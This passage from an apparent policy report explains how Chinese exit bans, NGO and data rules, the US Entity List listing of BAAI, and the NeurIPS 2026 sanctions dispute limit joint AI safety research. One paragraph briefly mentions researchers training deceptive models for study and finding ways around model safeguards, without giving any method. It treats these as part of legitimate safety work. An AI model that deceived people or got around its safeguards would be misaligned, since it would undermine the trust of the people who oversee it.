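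Article 4 also covers people who obtained travel documents by fraud or broke the law abroad in ways that harmed national security. It limits their bans to three years, but the technology ban has no stated limit. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. They don't have to if this could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher could first learn of a ban at the airport.

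Song and Guan's *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (2026), a commentary for the law firm Han Kun, stresses that a person's job or employer isn't enough for an exit ban and that there has to be a violation. It also points out that Article 12 of the older law already allowed exit bans on security grounds. On this reading, the order mainly gives officials a clearer rule to cite.

It is harder to say what counts as a violation. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether cloud storage, remote access or even a conversation could transfer controlled technology abroad, and to take particular care with AI research staff. China's rules on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, also define export broadly. In CSET's translation, the definition includes giving such items to foreigners through "cooperation, assistance, and other means".

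A researcher who explains her published method for making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests is probably safe, because China's export lists name particular technologies. The AI entries on the main list of restricted technologies include speech recognition and personalised recommendation, which have little to do with alignment. She would take a much larger risk by describing how her company trained an unreleased model, which might break her contract as well as an export rule. Article 4 also refers to "other regulations" without naming them.

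Foreigners can also be barred from entering or leaving China. Order 841 requires border officials to enforce entry bans on foreigners whom China has put on its countermeasures lists. Separate decrees from April 2026 allow exit bans on employees of foreign companies that help enforce foreign sanctions against China, according to The Financial Express. A safety researcher at an American company is unlikely to have had any part in enforcing sanctions, but the company's lawyers may still advise against a trip to Beijing.

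### Foreign charities and the police

China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations (NGOs) restricts Western charities that want to fund Chinese safety work. Since January 2017, it has put foreign non-profits under the supervision of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. To work in mainland China, a foreign foundation must either open a representative office, which requires an approved Chinese sponsor, or have a Chinese partner, such as a university or registered non-profit, file a temporary activity with the police. A temporary activity may last up to a year.

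A foreign foundation that has neither registered a representative office in mainland China nor filed for temporary activities may not run activities there or pay anyone there to run them. Chinese organisations and individuals may not take its money for that purpose. The police can confiscate the funds and, in serious cases, detain the people responsible for up to ten days.

Suppose a London charity wants to give $200,000 to three researchers in Beijing who test whether language models will explain how to make a pathogen. It can't lawfully send the money to their personal accounts. If they work at Tsinghua, the university can handle the grant and any filing. If they have their own small group, they will probably need a larger institution as a partner, and someone will have to describe the project to the police. Many institutions are reluctant to take on that role, especially if the project's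 title mentions pathogens.

The law exempts exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, hospitals and scientific research institutions, which remain under ordinary state rules. Berkeley and Tsinghua can therefore run a joint project without a police filing, and two people can write a paper together if no charity money enters China. There seems to be no public record of police action against an AI safety group under this law.

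Charity money is the easiest kind for an American professor to use on a joint project, since the federal bans on Chinese partners don't apply to it, but China's NGO law was written to control foreign charity money. The simplest way around both sets of rules is for the charity to pay for the Western half of the project while the Chinese institution pays its own staff. Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab have the money to do this, but a small independent group in Beijing can offer a foreign partner little except unpaid time.

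### Sending data abroad

China also restricts the data that researchers can send to foreign co-authors. Under the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, some transfers need a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. For others, the sender can sign a standard contract with the foreign recipient or obtain a certificate.

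The regulator loosened these rules in March 2024. Data from academic cooperation can now leave China without any of these steps if it contains no personal information and no "important data", the official term for data whose misuse could harm national security or the public interest. Researchers can assume that their data isn't "important" unless the authorities have told them it is or published a list that includes it. Non-sensitive personal information on fewer than 100,000 people a year is normally exempt too.

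Most joint safety papers should pass easily, because test questions, model answers and scoring code usually contain no personal information. Real chatbot conversations are harder to share because users talk about their health, which counts as sensitive information whatever the number of users. A Chinese company that wanted to share 5,000 conversations about self-harm with researchers at Oxford would have to make them truly anonymous or go through the contract or certification procedure. Long, personal conversations are difficult to anonymise, so the company may well share only summary figures.

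Under rules from 2018, Chinese scientists on government-funded projects who must give a foreign journal their data have to deposit it with their own institution first. This mostly causes delay, though it gives the institution a chance to object.

### Which limits have reached safety researchers

The withdrawal of Chinese funding for travel to NeurIPS in 2026, which applied to everyone in machine learning, is the limit that has most clearly affected safety researchers. The need for permission to travel has affected them almost as clearly, because most of China's technical safety work happens at universities and government-backed laboratories, and prominent university researchers have needed approval for years. There are no figures on how often employers refuse.

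Officials' warnings and the passport rules at private companies probably affect some safety staff, but the published reports don't mention any. The exit ban under Order 841, the NGO law and the data rules remain a general risk, though there is no publicly known case against a safety researcher. The lack of reported cases is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be in the United States, where refused students talk to reporters and universities sue. A Chinese scientist whose employer refuses a trip has good reason to give the organisers a different explanation, such as being busy.

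### Invitations to foreign scientists

China has meanwhile made it easier for foreign scientists to come. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young science and technology graduates. Unlike an ordinary work visa, it doesn't require an invitation from a Chinese employer. Holders may take part in research, exchanges and business. A new Mila PhD graduate, for example, could in principle spend several months visiting laboratories in Beijing before looking for a job. The National Natural Science Foundation of China also offers grants to foreign scientists at several stages of their careers, if they work at a Chinese institution.

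There seems to be no published count of K visas. Earlier efforts seem to have achieved little, since almost all the NeurIPS authors working in China in 2025 had also trained there. They submitted their papers before the K visa existed, so a later conference will be a fairer test of the visa.

Collaboration is also harder because few Western researchers speak Chinese and an American who takes a Chinese grant may lose federal funding at home. The K visa was unpopular with many young Chinese, who complained online that foreigners would compete with them for scarce jobs.

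Short visits matter more for joint safety work than permanent moves, and they have become easier. In 2026 citizens of most EU countries could enter China without a visa for up to 30 days, so a researcher from Munich could decide in June to attend the July conference in Shanghai. Americans could enter without a visa only on the way to a third country, for up to ten days, which is long enough to attend the conference.

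## The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the US Entity List

Western safety researchers in Beijing have good reason to visit the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which trains its own models, runs a large annual conference, and in 2024 hosted a meeting of senior Chinese and Western scientists on the risks of advanced AI. The US Commerce Department added BAAI to the Entity List in March 2025. The listing does not restrict most open research, but it restricts some kinds of sharing that matter to safety researchers.

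### The listing and BAAI's protest

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, announced 80 additions to the list on 25 March 2025 in *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). BIS's legal notice, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), covers BAAI together with the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology. BIS accuses both of acquiring or trying to acquire American items "in support of China's military modernization". It also says they developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes.

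The notice gives no examples and does not distinguish between the two organisations' actions. It lists them in neighbouring rooms on the same floor of a Beijing building, which suggests a close connection. BAAI is known for its models, so the remark about chips may refer mainly to the company. A committee of officials from several departments decides on additions by majority vote. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe" the accusation, based on specific facts, but doesn't have to publish them, so outsiders can't judge whether BIS is right about BAAI.

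ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* reports that BAAI said it was shocked that a private non-profit research institution had been listed, and called the decision wrong and without factual basis. Cheng's (2025) *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* reports that BAAI also said its research is publicly accessible and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety. Neither point really answers the accusation, because an army can use a published model and an institute can do both safety and defence work. BAAI's description of itself as private also leaves out its government backing.

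BAAI can ask the committee to remove it from the list. Removal requires a unanimous vote and a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. As of late 2026, BAAI still appears to be on the list. Anyone planning a project can check the current version in Supplement No. 4 to Part 744 of the BIS regulations.

### What the regulations cover

Whether American export law applies depends first on the item being sent. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology (information needed to develop, make or use something). Almost anything made in the United States or sent from there is subject to the EAR, as are some foreign products made with American technology. Most of these items don't need a licence. For example, a company can usually send an ordinary office laptop to a customer in China without one.

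Because BAAI is on the Entity List, exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send it any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), even a laptop that would not otherwise need one. Officials review applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to. BAAI's entry also extends the requirement to certain products made abroad with American technology. This matters most for AI chips, since factories in Taiwan make many of them with American tools.

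BAAI's listing does not change which information is subject to the EAR. In a rule about technical standards groups, BIS (2020) wrote that the test of whether technology is subject to the EAR is the same whether or not a listed organisation takes part. The SDN list differs in that it also bans services.

Two exemptions cover most academic work, and both appear in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024):

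- **Published information.** Technology and software fall outside the EAR once the public can get them without restriction, for example on a website or at an open conference. The exemption also covers manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that an author sends to co-authors, reviewers or other researchers before publication, if the author intends to make them public.
- **Fundamental research.** This is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons. Technology and software that come out of it are exempt if the researchers intend to publish them.

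The fundamental research exemption applies to a project's results, but not automatically to its inputs. If a company lends a university its confidential software for a study, the software is still subject to the EAR even though the paper isn't. The exemption still applies if a sponsor checks a draft for its own confidential information or delays it briefly to protect a patent, but not if the sponsor can suppress the results for other commercial reasons.

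### When a conversation is an export

The deemed-export rule described earlier also covers foreign visitors to American universities. Sharing technology with most Chinese citizens requires a licence only if exporting it to China would, and much ordinary university software doesn't need one. If the visitor works for BAAI, the listing also applies, so sharing any unpublished technology or source code subject to the EAR may require a licence.

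Whether someone works for a listed organisation therefore matters. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025) explains that the restrictions on a listed university apply to its employees but not its students, because a student is not an integral part of the institution. An American company may also hire a former employee of a listed organisation after extra checks.

BIS's answers don't make clear how to treat a doctoral student from an unlisted university, such as Peking University, who interns at BAAI. She looks like an employee if BAAI pays her, but may not be one if she only uses a desk there. An American colleague can't tell which is true from her email address, so the safest assumption is that the restrictions apply.

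### What a Western researcher may do with a BAAI colleague

Suppose a researcher at Berkeley and an engineer at BAAI want to study how easily people can trick language models into giving dangerous advice. The table shows how export law alone would likely treat each thing they might do together.

| Activity | Licence needed? | How sure is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Write an open paper | No | Very sure |
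| Review each other's drafts | No | Very sure if the work is for publication |
| Share unpublished code | No if they will publish it, otherwise normally yes | Fairly sure |
| Share unpublished model weights | Probably the same as for code | Less sure |
| Lend a small amount of computing power | Probably not | Unsure |
| Attend an open BAAI conference | No | Very sure |

The closest BIS comes to addressing papers directly is its guidance that companies may do joint research with listed universities if the work remains fundamental research. The same reasoning covers a listed institute. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal ever accepts it. The Berkeley researcher can therefore email results and ideas to Beijing throughout the project. Someone at a company like OpenAI has to be more careful, because the exemption doesn't apply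 if the employer reserves the right to keep the findings secret.

Drafts are easy to exchange because the published-information exemption covers those sent to co-authors and reviewers. Reading a BAAI draft is not an export, and comments sent back would normally count as part of fundamental research. IEEE, an engineering society that runs many journals and conferences, tells employees of listed organisations that they can submit papers, edit and peer review.

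The rules for sharing code depend on what its author plans to do with it. If the pair will release their test code with the paper, sending it to BAAI a month early is much like sending a manuscript. If Berkeley wants to keep the code private, the researcher would need a licence to send it, which BIS would probably refuse. The simplest solution is to put the code on a public website first, where BAAI can download it like anyone else.

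BIS has given less guidance on model weights. In January 2025 it created a control on the weights of the most advanced models, which it never enforced and then abolished in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BAAI's listing still restricts its access to those weights, because the listing covers every item subject to the EAR. It doesn't cover weights that a developer has already released to everyone, because they count as published.

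This creates a particular difficulty for safety research. A researcher who trains a model to behave deceptively in order to study it, or who finds working ways around a model's safeguards, may think the weights or methods too dangerous to publish and want to share them only with a few trusted laboratories. But the exemptions cover only what the author intends to make public. The researcher could release a dangerous model to everyone, including the BAAI engineer, but might need a licence to send it to him privately.

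Computing power is the least certain case. BIS used to advise that providing it was not subject to the EAR, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. On 19 November 2026 a new rule took effect that requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres abroad that provide more than a set amount of computing power to organisations based in China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the threshold is roughly the maximum output of 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

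An account on eight such chips would use about 1% of the threshold, and the rule concerns data centres outside the United States, so a login to Berkeley's own cluster seems safe. But the account must not give the BAAI engineer access to unpublished software, since that would be a release of the software. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule, because Congress never passed a bill meant to provide it. Courts may eventually have to decide. A university would be sensible to ask BIS for advice before giving a listed institute access to its computers.

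Attending the conference is simpler. At an open meeting, a speaker may present anything she would be willing to publish, and the EAR doesn't stop her from listening. Talking privately afterwards about her employer's unreleased code could break the rules, and so could leaving a laptop with her hosts. The Entity List wouldn't forbid BAAI from paying her hotel bill, since BIS said in its *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020) that a listing does not limit payments. Her university or a federal funder might still object.

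Code that an Oxford researcher writes herself in Britain is usually outside the EAR, so the American listing doesn't affect it, although British export controls might. But if she forwards unpublished American code to BAAI, she is re-exporting an American item and needs the same licence as someone in Berkeley.

### Other AI organisations on the list

BAAI joined a list that already included several of China's best-known AI organisations. The closest comparison is Zhipu, a Beijing company that makes the GLM models. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, spoke on a panel at BAAI's conference in June 2024. In January 2025 BIS (2025) added Zhipu and related companies, ten in all, saying that they advance China's military modernisation through AI research. BIS published no evidence for either listing. The listings came ten weeks apart, Zhipu's under Biden and BAAI's under Trump, so they reflect the views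 of more than one administration.

SenseTime, known for facial recognition, has been listed since October 2019. American officials gave a different reason for its listing, linking it to the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Harbin Institute of Technology was added in June 2020 for seeking American items for Chinese military programmes. Beihang University has been on the list since 2001, apparently because of missile research. Sugon and Inspur, both large makers of computing equipment, were added in 2019 and 2023.

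The Entity List therefore covers very different accusations. Someone might refuse to work with SenseTime over human rights but accept a project with BAAI, or the reverse. Export law does not make that distinction for open research, so a robustness paper with a Harbin professor is as legal as one with a BAAI engineer. The universities are easier to work with in one way, because the restrictions on their staff do not apply to their students.

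BIS did not name Shanghai AI Lab, Tsinghua or Peking University in these notices, so they remain possible partners for American researchers who find BAAI's listing too troublesome.

### The rule on majority-owned companies

Until 2025, a listing applied only to the named organisation and its branches. It did not cover a subsidiary that was a separate legal company, unless the subsidiary acted as a front. On 30 September 2025, BIS tried to close this gap with what lawyers call the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations together own 50% or more. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of a company owned 30% by one listed party and 20% by another, which the rule would cover.

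The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, under a trade truce in which China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, to match an extension of the truce. The restrictions will return then unless BIS acts again.

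The rule would change little for BAAI itself. It would cover any company that BAAI half owns, but not a start-up that its former staff founded on their own or a university whose professors work at BAAI part-time. It could matter more for a Zhipu subsidiary in Singapore that is not listed by name. A safety group there could receive unpublished American test code today, subject to the ordinary controls, but would need a licence if the rule returned. Joint papers would stay exempt either way.

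The practical problem would be finding out who owns each company. Searching the list for a name takes a minute, but checking ownership records in several countries takes much longer. A small safety non-profit without a lawyer might find it easier to stop sharing unpublished code with any Chinese-owned company.

### BAAI's contacts since the listing

BAAI has kept some of its Western contacts. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton gave talks at its conference in June 2025, about ten weeks after the listing. Both are professors in Canada, so their talks are weak evidence about whether Americans stayed away. No one seems to have published a count of BAAI's papers with Western co-authors before and after March 2025, so it is unclear whether joint research has fallen.

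The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) predicted that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. The law only partly supports that prediction. BAAI lost easy access to American chips, commercial software and confidential research code. A laboratory with fewer good chips can run fewer safety experiments and has less to offer a foreign partner. But the law did not restrict papers, peer review or open conferences.

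Universities and laboratories go further than the law requires. The University of Southern California says its export control manager must vet every research collaboration with a listed institution, as well as visitors who work for one. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, reviews guest lectures and trips to listed organisations, according to its *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List*. Its reviewers consider questions such as whether the work counts as fundamental research. They can approve the activity, but the review takes time.

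BIS encourages some of this caution by telling American companies that dealings of any kind with a listed organisation carry a "red flag" and that they should be careful. Its records suggest that universities rarely get into trouble, though. Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024) reports that in ten years BIS received at least nine disclosures from universities about possibly illegal exports to listed organisations, some involving genetic material. Universities may have missed or hidden other cases, but this is a small number for a country with thousands of research projects involving China.

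A university lawyer has little to gain from approving a joint paper and would be held responsible for any violation. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China in 2026 that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told the magazine that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. Neither was talking specifically about BAAI, and most Chinese universities aren't on the Entity List.

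AI research partnerships between the US and China peaked in 2019, well before BAAI's listing, according to Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications spanning 25 years. Any fall in the number of BAAI's American co-authors since 2025 could therefore be part of an older decline. If joint papers fell by similar amounts at BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab, the listing probably wasn't the main cause. Even if they fell only at BAAI, the law would explain little of the fall directly, because open papers never needed a licence. More likely causes would be caution among researchers and their universities, or a shortage of chips at BAAI.

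## The NeurIPS 2026 dispute over sanctioned institutions

In March 2026 the American foundation that runs NeurIPS announced that it would not accept papers from sanctioned institutions, a stricter rule than American law requires. Within four days, Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott, and the foundation apologised and narrowed the rule. Nearly all Chinese safety researchers could then submit papers as before, but at least one Chinese body kept its penalties for taking part in the conference.

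### From the handbook to the apology

NeurIPS published its 2026 handbook for authors and reviewers on 23 March. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog analysis, quotes the original clause, in which the foundation wrote that US law barred it from providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to "individuals representing sanctioned institutions". The foundation said it would therefore not accept or publish their papers. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions.

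The clause linked to a search tool from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers sanctions. The tool searches the SDN list together with several milder ones. One of the milder lists covers Chinese companies that the US government links to the military, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and it only bars Americans from trading in their securities. An author who searched for "Huawei" would have found a match and could reasonably have concluded that Huawei's papers were banned.

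On Wednesday the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* reports that CCF also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences and journals. Many Chinese universities use this catalogue to judge computer scientists' publications, so the threat mattered even to researchers with no interest in the politics.

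The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar call on Thursday. Some reviewers inside and outside China were already pulling out. According to Caixin Global, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng of Tencent declined senior roles at the conference, and Jiang Nan, a professor at the University of Illinois, declined to review, for the first time since 2020. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, said she would not referee any papers. She had no connection with a listed institution and called the policy absurd.

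On Friday 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, stopped accepting applications for travel funding to NeurIPS 2026. It also said it would not count papers from the conference as representative work in its evaluations. Soon afterwards, according to the Reuters journalist Baptista, NeurIPS apologised on X and said the restriction applied only to organisations and people on the SDN list.

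Global Times reports that the original handbook used the narrow SDN wording. This is probably wrong, because Caixin Global described the wider wording on Thursday, before the apology. Under the narrow wording, Huawei could have submitted papers, and CCF would have had much less to object to.

### Why peer review may count as a service

The ban on providing services to SDNs covers free services too, and it binds the NeurIPS Foundation, a non-profit registered in California, wherever the conference meets. Peer review is arguably a service because the foundation finds several experts to read each submission, passes on their criticism and lets the authors respond. The authors get skilled help with their work and, if the paper is accepted, a publication.

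No court has ruled on the question. The law protects the import and export of information, but that protection covers finished works, and it is unclear whether it extends to helping an author improve one. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from countries under embargo. The Transmitter reports that the reversal let IEEE keep reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Cuba and elsewhere. According to Caixin Global's summary, substantially rewriting or co-writing a paper could still have counted as a prohibited service. Those decisions concerned whole countries rather than named SDNs, but ordinary peer review is the same activity in both cases.

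In a more recent case about conferences, settled in 2024, OFAC accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at a public event was not a prohibited service, under conditions that included no payments and no technical assistance. Peer review is harder to defend under those conditions because detailed criticism of a method closely resembles technical assistance.

NeurIPS took a cautious but defensible position on SDNs. OFAC can fine an organisation for breaking the rules unknowingly, and a conference has little to gain from testing the law on behalf of a handful of authors. NeurIPS could have asked OFAC for a licence or guidance. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London who was born in Iran, told The Transmitter that the organisers should have said in the handbook whether they had tried.

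NeurIPS can review papers from institutions that are only on the Entity List, such as Harbin Institute of Technology, because that list doesn't ban services.

### Institutions under the broad and narrow rules

The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026), an AFP report, names Huawei, SMIC, the drone maker DJI, China Telecom, Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University as institutions under some form of American sanction. Unlike the companies, the two universities would not appear in the OFAC tool, because they are on the Entity List, which it does not search. An author from Beihang who followed the link would have found nothing, but one who read the clause might have worried, because the foundation also mentioned "trade restrictions" there. The same doubt would have applied to BAAI.

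| Institutions | Relevant US list | In the OFAC search tool? | Can submit under the final rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, SMIC, SenseTime, Megvii | Treasury's securities list | Yes | Yes |
| Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang, BAAI | Entity List | No | Yes |
| Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company | SDN list | Yes | No |

Several of the companies in the first row are on the Entity List as well, which makes no difference to their papers.

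Tang (2026) reports in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that the SDN list contains about 873 Chinese entities. Few do machine learning research. The Treasury added Integrity Technology Group in 2025 over its alleged part in hacking, and others are shipping companies, chemical suppliers and trading firms. According to Caixin Global's machine-written summary, the list includes no Chinese university. The summary is weak evidence because it wrongly describes Huawei as an SDN, but no report of the dispute names a Chinese university that the narrow rule would exclude.

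The final text, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars SDNs and anyone whom NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". The conference will consider papers from parties that the government has labelled "Non-SDN", including Huawei. The passage, which the foundation had just corrected, contains a harmless error: it places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

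The phrase "affiliated with" could still exclude people whom the law doesn't. Suppose a professor in Shanghai consults one day a week for a company on the SDN list and writes a safety paper with two colleagues in London on university time. Under sanctions law, the main question is whether he is acting for the company, and here he isn't. Under the NeurIPS rule, his affiliation alone could disqualify the paper for all three. The organisers would probably know about his consulting, since NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to keep their affiliations up to date on OpenReview and to include part-time consulting. The number of papers the rule has stopped isn't public and may well be zero.

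### IEEE and Huawei in 2019

Chinese computer scientists had a similar dispute with IEEE in 2019. That May, the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, and IEEE told its journals not to use Huawei employees as reviewers or editors, though they could still submit papers. CCF protested then too, and IEEE lifted the ban within days of it becoming public.

AFP reported that strong opposition from Chinese academics forced IEEE to back down. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* instead credits the Commerce Department, which clarified that export controls did not stop Huawei staff from reviewing. Both are probably right, since the protest gave IEEE a strong reason to settle the matter quickly and the department's answer let it do so without legal risk.

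NeurIPS had no such answer in 2026. OFAC has issued no public clarification on peer review, and the foundation changed only its own reading of its duties. It could change that reading again after a new legal opinion, or after OFAC fined another publisher. A Chinese author therefore has less assurance about NeurIPS than a Huawei reviewer had about IEEE after June 2019.

### A legal mistake or politicised science

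In the apology, which was still on the conference's home page at the end of November, the organisers said that "miscommunication" between the foundation and its legal team had led the foundation to link to a tool covering more restrictions than it had to follow (NeurIPS, 2026). They denied any intention to restrict participation beyond what the law required, and described the revised policy as consistent with NeurIPS's past practice and with the policies of IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), another large American publisher.

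This explains the link better than the wording, because somebody also wrote "sanctioned institutions" where the law called for "SDNs", and the foundation had to rewrite that as well. Still, carelessness seems much more likely than a deliberate ban. No evidence has emerged that the US government asked for the rule, and The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026) notes that Huawei had been a sponsor of the conference. If the foundation had decided on principle to exclude a sponsor, it would probably have defended the decision for longer than four days.

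CAST accused NeurIPS of introducing "political hegemony" into academic exchange, and CCF said that barring particular institutions politicised research. The charge fairly described the effect of the rule's first version, whatever the motive, because Huawei's researchers would have lost a place to publish for reasons unrelated to their papers. It is weaker against the final rule. CCF asked NeurIPS to restore equal rights for all institutions, but the foundation can't do that for SDNs without risking prosecution.

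A stronger version of the Chinese complaint is that researchers all over the world depend on NeurIPS for their careers, but one government's sanctions decide who may submit, and that government can add a name without consulting any of them. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, nobody from a mainland Chinese institution sat on the foundation's 2025 board. Tan Zhi Xuan welcomed the correction but wrote that she still disliked academic publishing being "subject to unilateral U.S. control".

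Some researchers wanted the foundation to leave American jurisdiction, which would require it to register in another country. Moving the conference would not be enough, as it was already going to Sydney. Even if the foundation registered elsewhere, American citizens among its reviewers and organisers would still be bound by American sanctions wherever they lived. The new host country would also have its own sanctions list, though perhaps a shorter one.

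CAST's response was also political. It took travel money and recognition away from Chinese researchers, most of whom worked at institutions the rule never covered, and it kept doing so after NeurIPS narrowed the rule.

### Chinese authors and reviewers as leverage

CCF's call was a serious threat because the conference depends heavily on researchers in China. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts the share of accepted papers from mainland institutions at 12% to 15%, which is almost certainly too low, given Carnegie China's figure of about 41% for authors. The Wire China cites an analysis by AI World, which maps the AI industry, showing that China presented more papers than the United States that year and that Tsinghua contributed the most of any institution.

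The loss of reviewers was probably the more urgent worry. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 20,000 reviewers and over 21,500 submissions. The organisers publish no breakdown by country, but if 40% of both came from China and all of those researchers had stayed away, the conference would have lost 8,000 reviewers and 8,600 papers. Each remaining reviewer would have had about as much work as before, so the conference could have run normally, though it would have been much smaller.

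A partial boycott would have been harder to manage. If the same researchers had kept submitting papers but refused to review, each remaining reviewer would have had two thirds more to read. That was a realistic danger, because researchers lose very little by declining to review, whereas withholding a finished paper can keep a student from getting a job. The dispute also broke out while the organisers were signing up reviewers, before the May submission deadline.

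This pressure probably explains why NeurIPS apologized just hours after CAST's announcement. NeurIPS didn't give up anything the law required. Researchers outside China had also objected, and the original rule was so hard to justify legally that the foundation would probably have had to correct it eventually.

The ACM, another American publisher, is in the same position. Its representative Scott Delman told The Wire China that 40% of the 40,000 articles the ACM published in 2025 had a corresponding author based in China. A similar mistake by the ACM would give Chinese societies the same kind of leverage.

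### What followed the apology

The Wire China reported in April that CAST had kept both measures after the apology, and CAST doesn't seem to have announced their end since. Its refusal to recognise the papers applies only to its own programmes, and it said it would still respect the judgement of Chinese academic societies that assess a paper separately. The National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of university research, is a different organisation and doesn't appear to have taken a similar step. CCF had threatened to strike NeurIPS from its catalogue unless the conference corrected the rule, and there is no report that it carried out the threat.

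The political mood may have mattered more to individual researchers than the formal rules. A Chinese scientist who had been an area chair, a senior organiser of reviews, told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit in 2026 because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different regions and companies and wanted different things. Both spoke anonymously a few weeks before the deadline, so their accounts are evidence of what people were considering, not of how many stayed away.

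Any joint project could have the second researcher's problem. A doctoral student in Toronto may need a NeurIPS paper to get a job, while her co-author in Beijing would rather avoid one that year. They can send the work to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) instead, which usually takes submissions in September, and lose about four months. The delay is a nuisance for most safety papers, but a test of a particular model's safeguards can be out of date by then.

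ICLR and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the other two leading conferences in the field, seem to have stayed out of the dispute. Both had closed submissions for their 2026 meetings before March. American non-profits run them, so they face the same ban on serving SDNs, but neither seems to have announced a change of rules. CCF called for a boycott of NeurIPS only. If the next ICLR has an unusual jump in papers from China, some of them would probably otherwise have gone to NeurIPS.

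As of late November 2026, the organisers seemed to have published no figures on Chinese submissions, acceptances or registrations. The conference runs in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris. The available information shows no sign of a collapse in overall interest. The organisers kept waiting lists for Sydney and Atlanta before reopening registration for the remaining places, and workshop proposals rose well above the previous year's number. People from Peking University and Ant Group were still on the organising committee. But NeurIPS is growing so fast that it could lose a few thousand Chinese papers without a visible drop in overall interest.

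The best test of the boycott's effect will be to apply Carnegie China's method to the 2026 papers and see whether the share of authors working in China rose or fell from 41%. A fall of ten points would be hard to explain without the boycott. A small change in either direction would be hard to interpret, because the share had been rising by four or five points a year before the dispute, and nobody knows how it would have changed otherwise.

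### Safety workshops

Much of the contact between safety researchers at NeurIPS happens in its workshops, one-day meetings on a single topic where people present and debate unfinished work. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 477 workshop proposals. The 48 workshops in Sydney include some on testing AI systems, the safety and security of AI agents, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. A workshop in Paris covers the security of language models.

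Even the first version of the rule would not have shut out the main Chinese safety groups, because Tsinghua, Peking University and Shanghai AI Lab were on neither the SDN list nor the securities list. But The Wire China understood the rule to cover collaborators of listed companies too, so a Tsinghua safety paper with one Huawei co-author could have been ineligible. The final rule does not exclude such a paper.

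For workshops, unlike the main conference, losing CAST's recognition matters little, because workshop papers do little for a Chinese researcher's career. Losing CAST's travel money matters more, because most of a workshop's value comes from attending in person. A professor with a large grant can pay for a student's flight to Sydney, and a company can send its own staff. Students in small groups are the most likely to miss the trip, and for many of them it would have been a first chance to meet the Western researchers whose papers they read.

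Chinese researchers who attend may meet fewer Western colleagues than in earlier years for a reason unrelated to the boycott. NeurIPS (2026) lists three sites with overlapping dates, so a safety researcher from Beijing is likely to be in Sydney while many Americans are in Atlanta and many Europeans are in Paris. This will make it hard to tell how much of any drop in contact between Chinese and Western safety researchers at the conference the dispute caused.

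## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and other meetings of scientists

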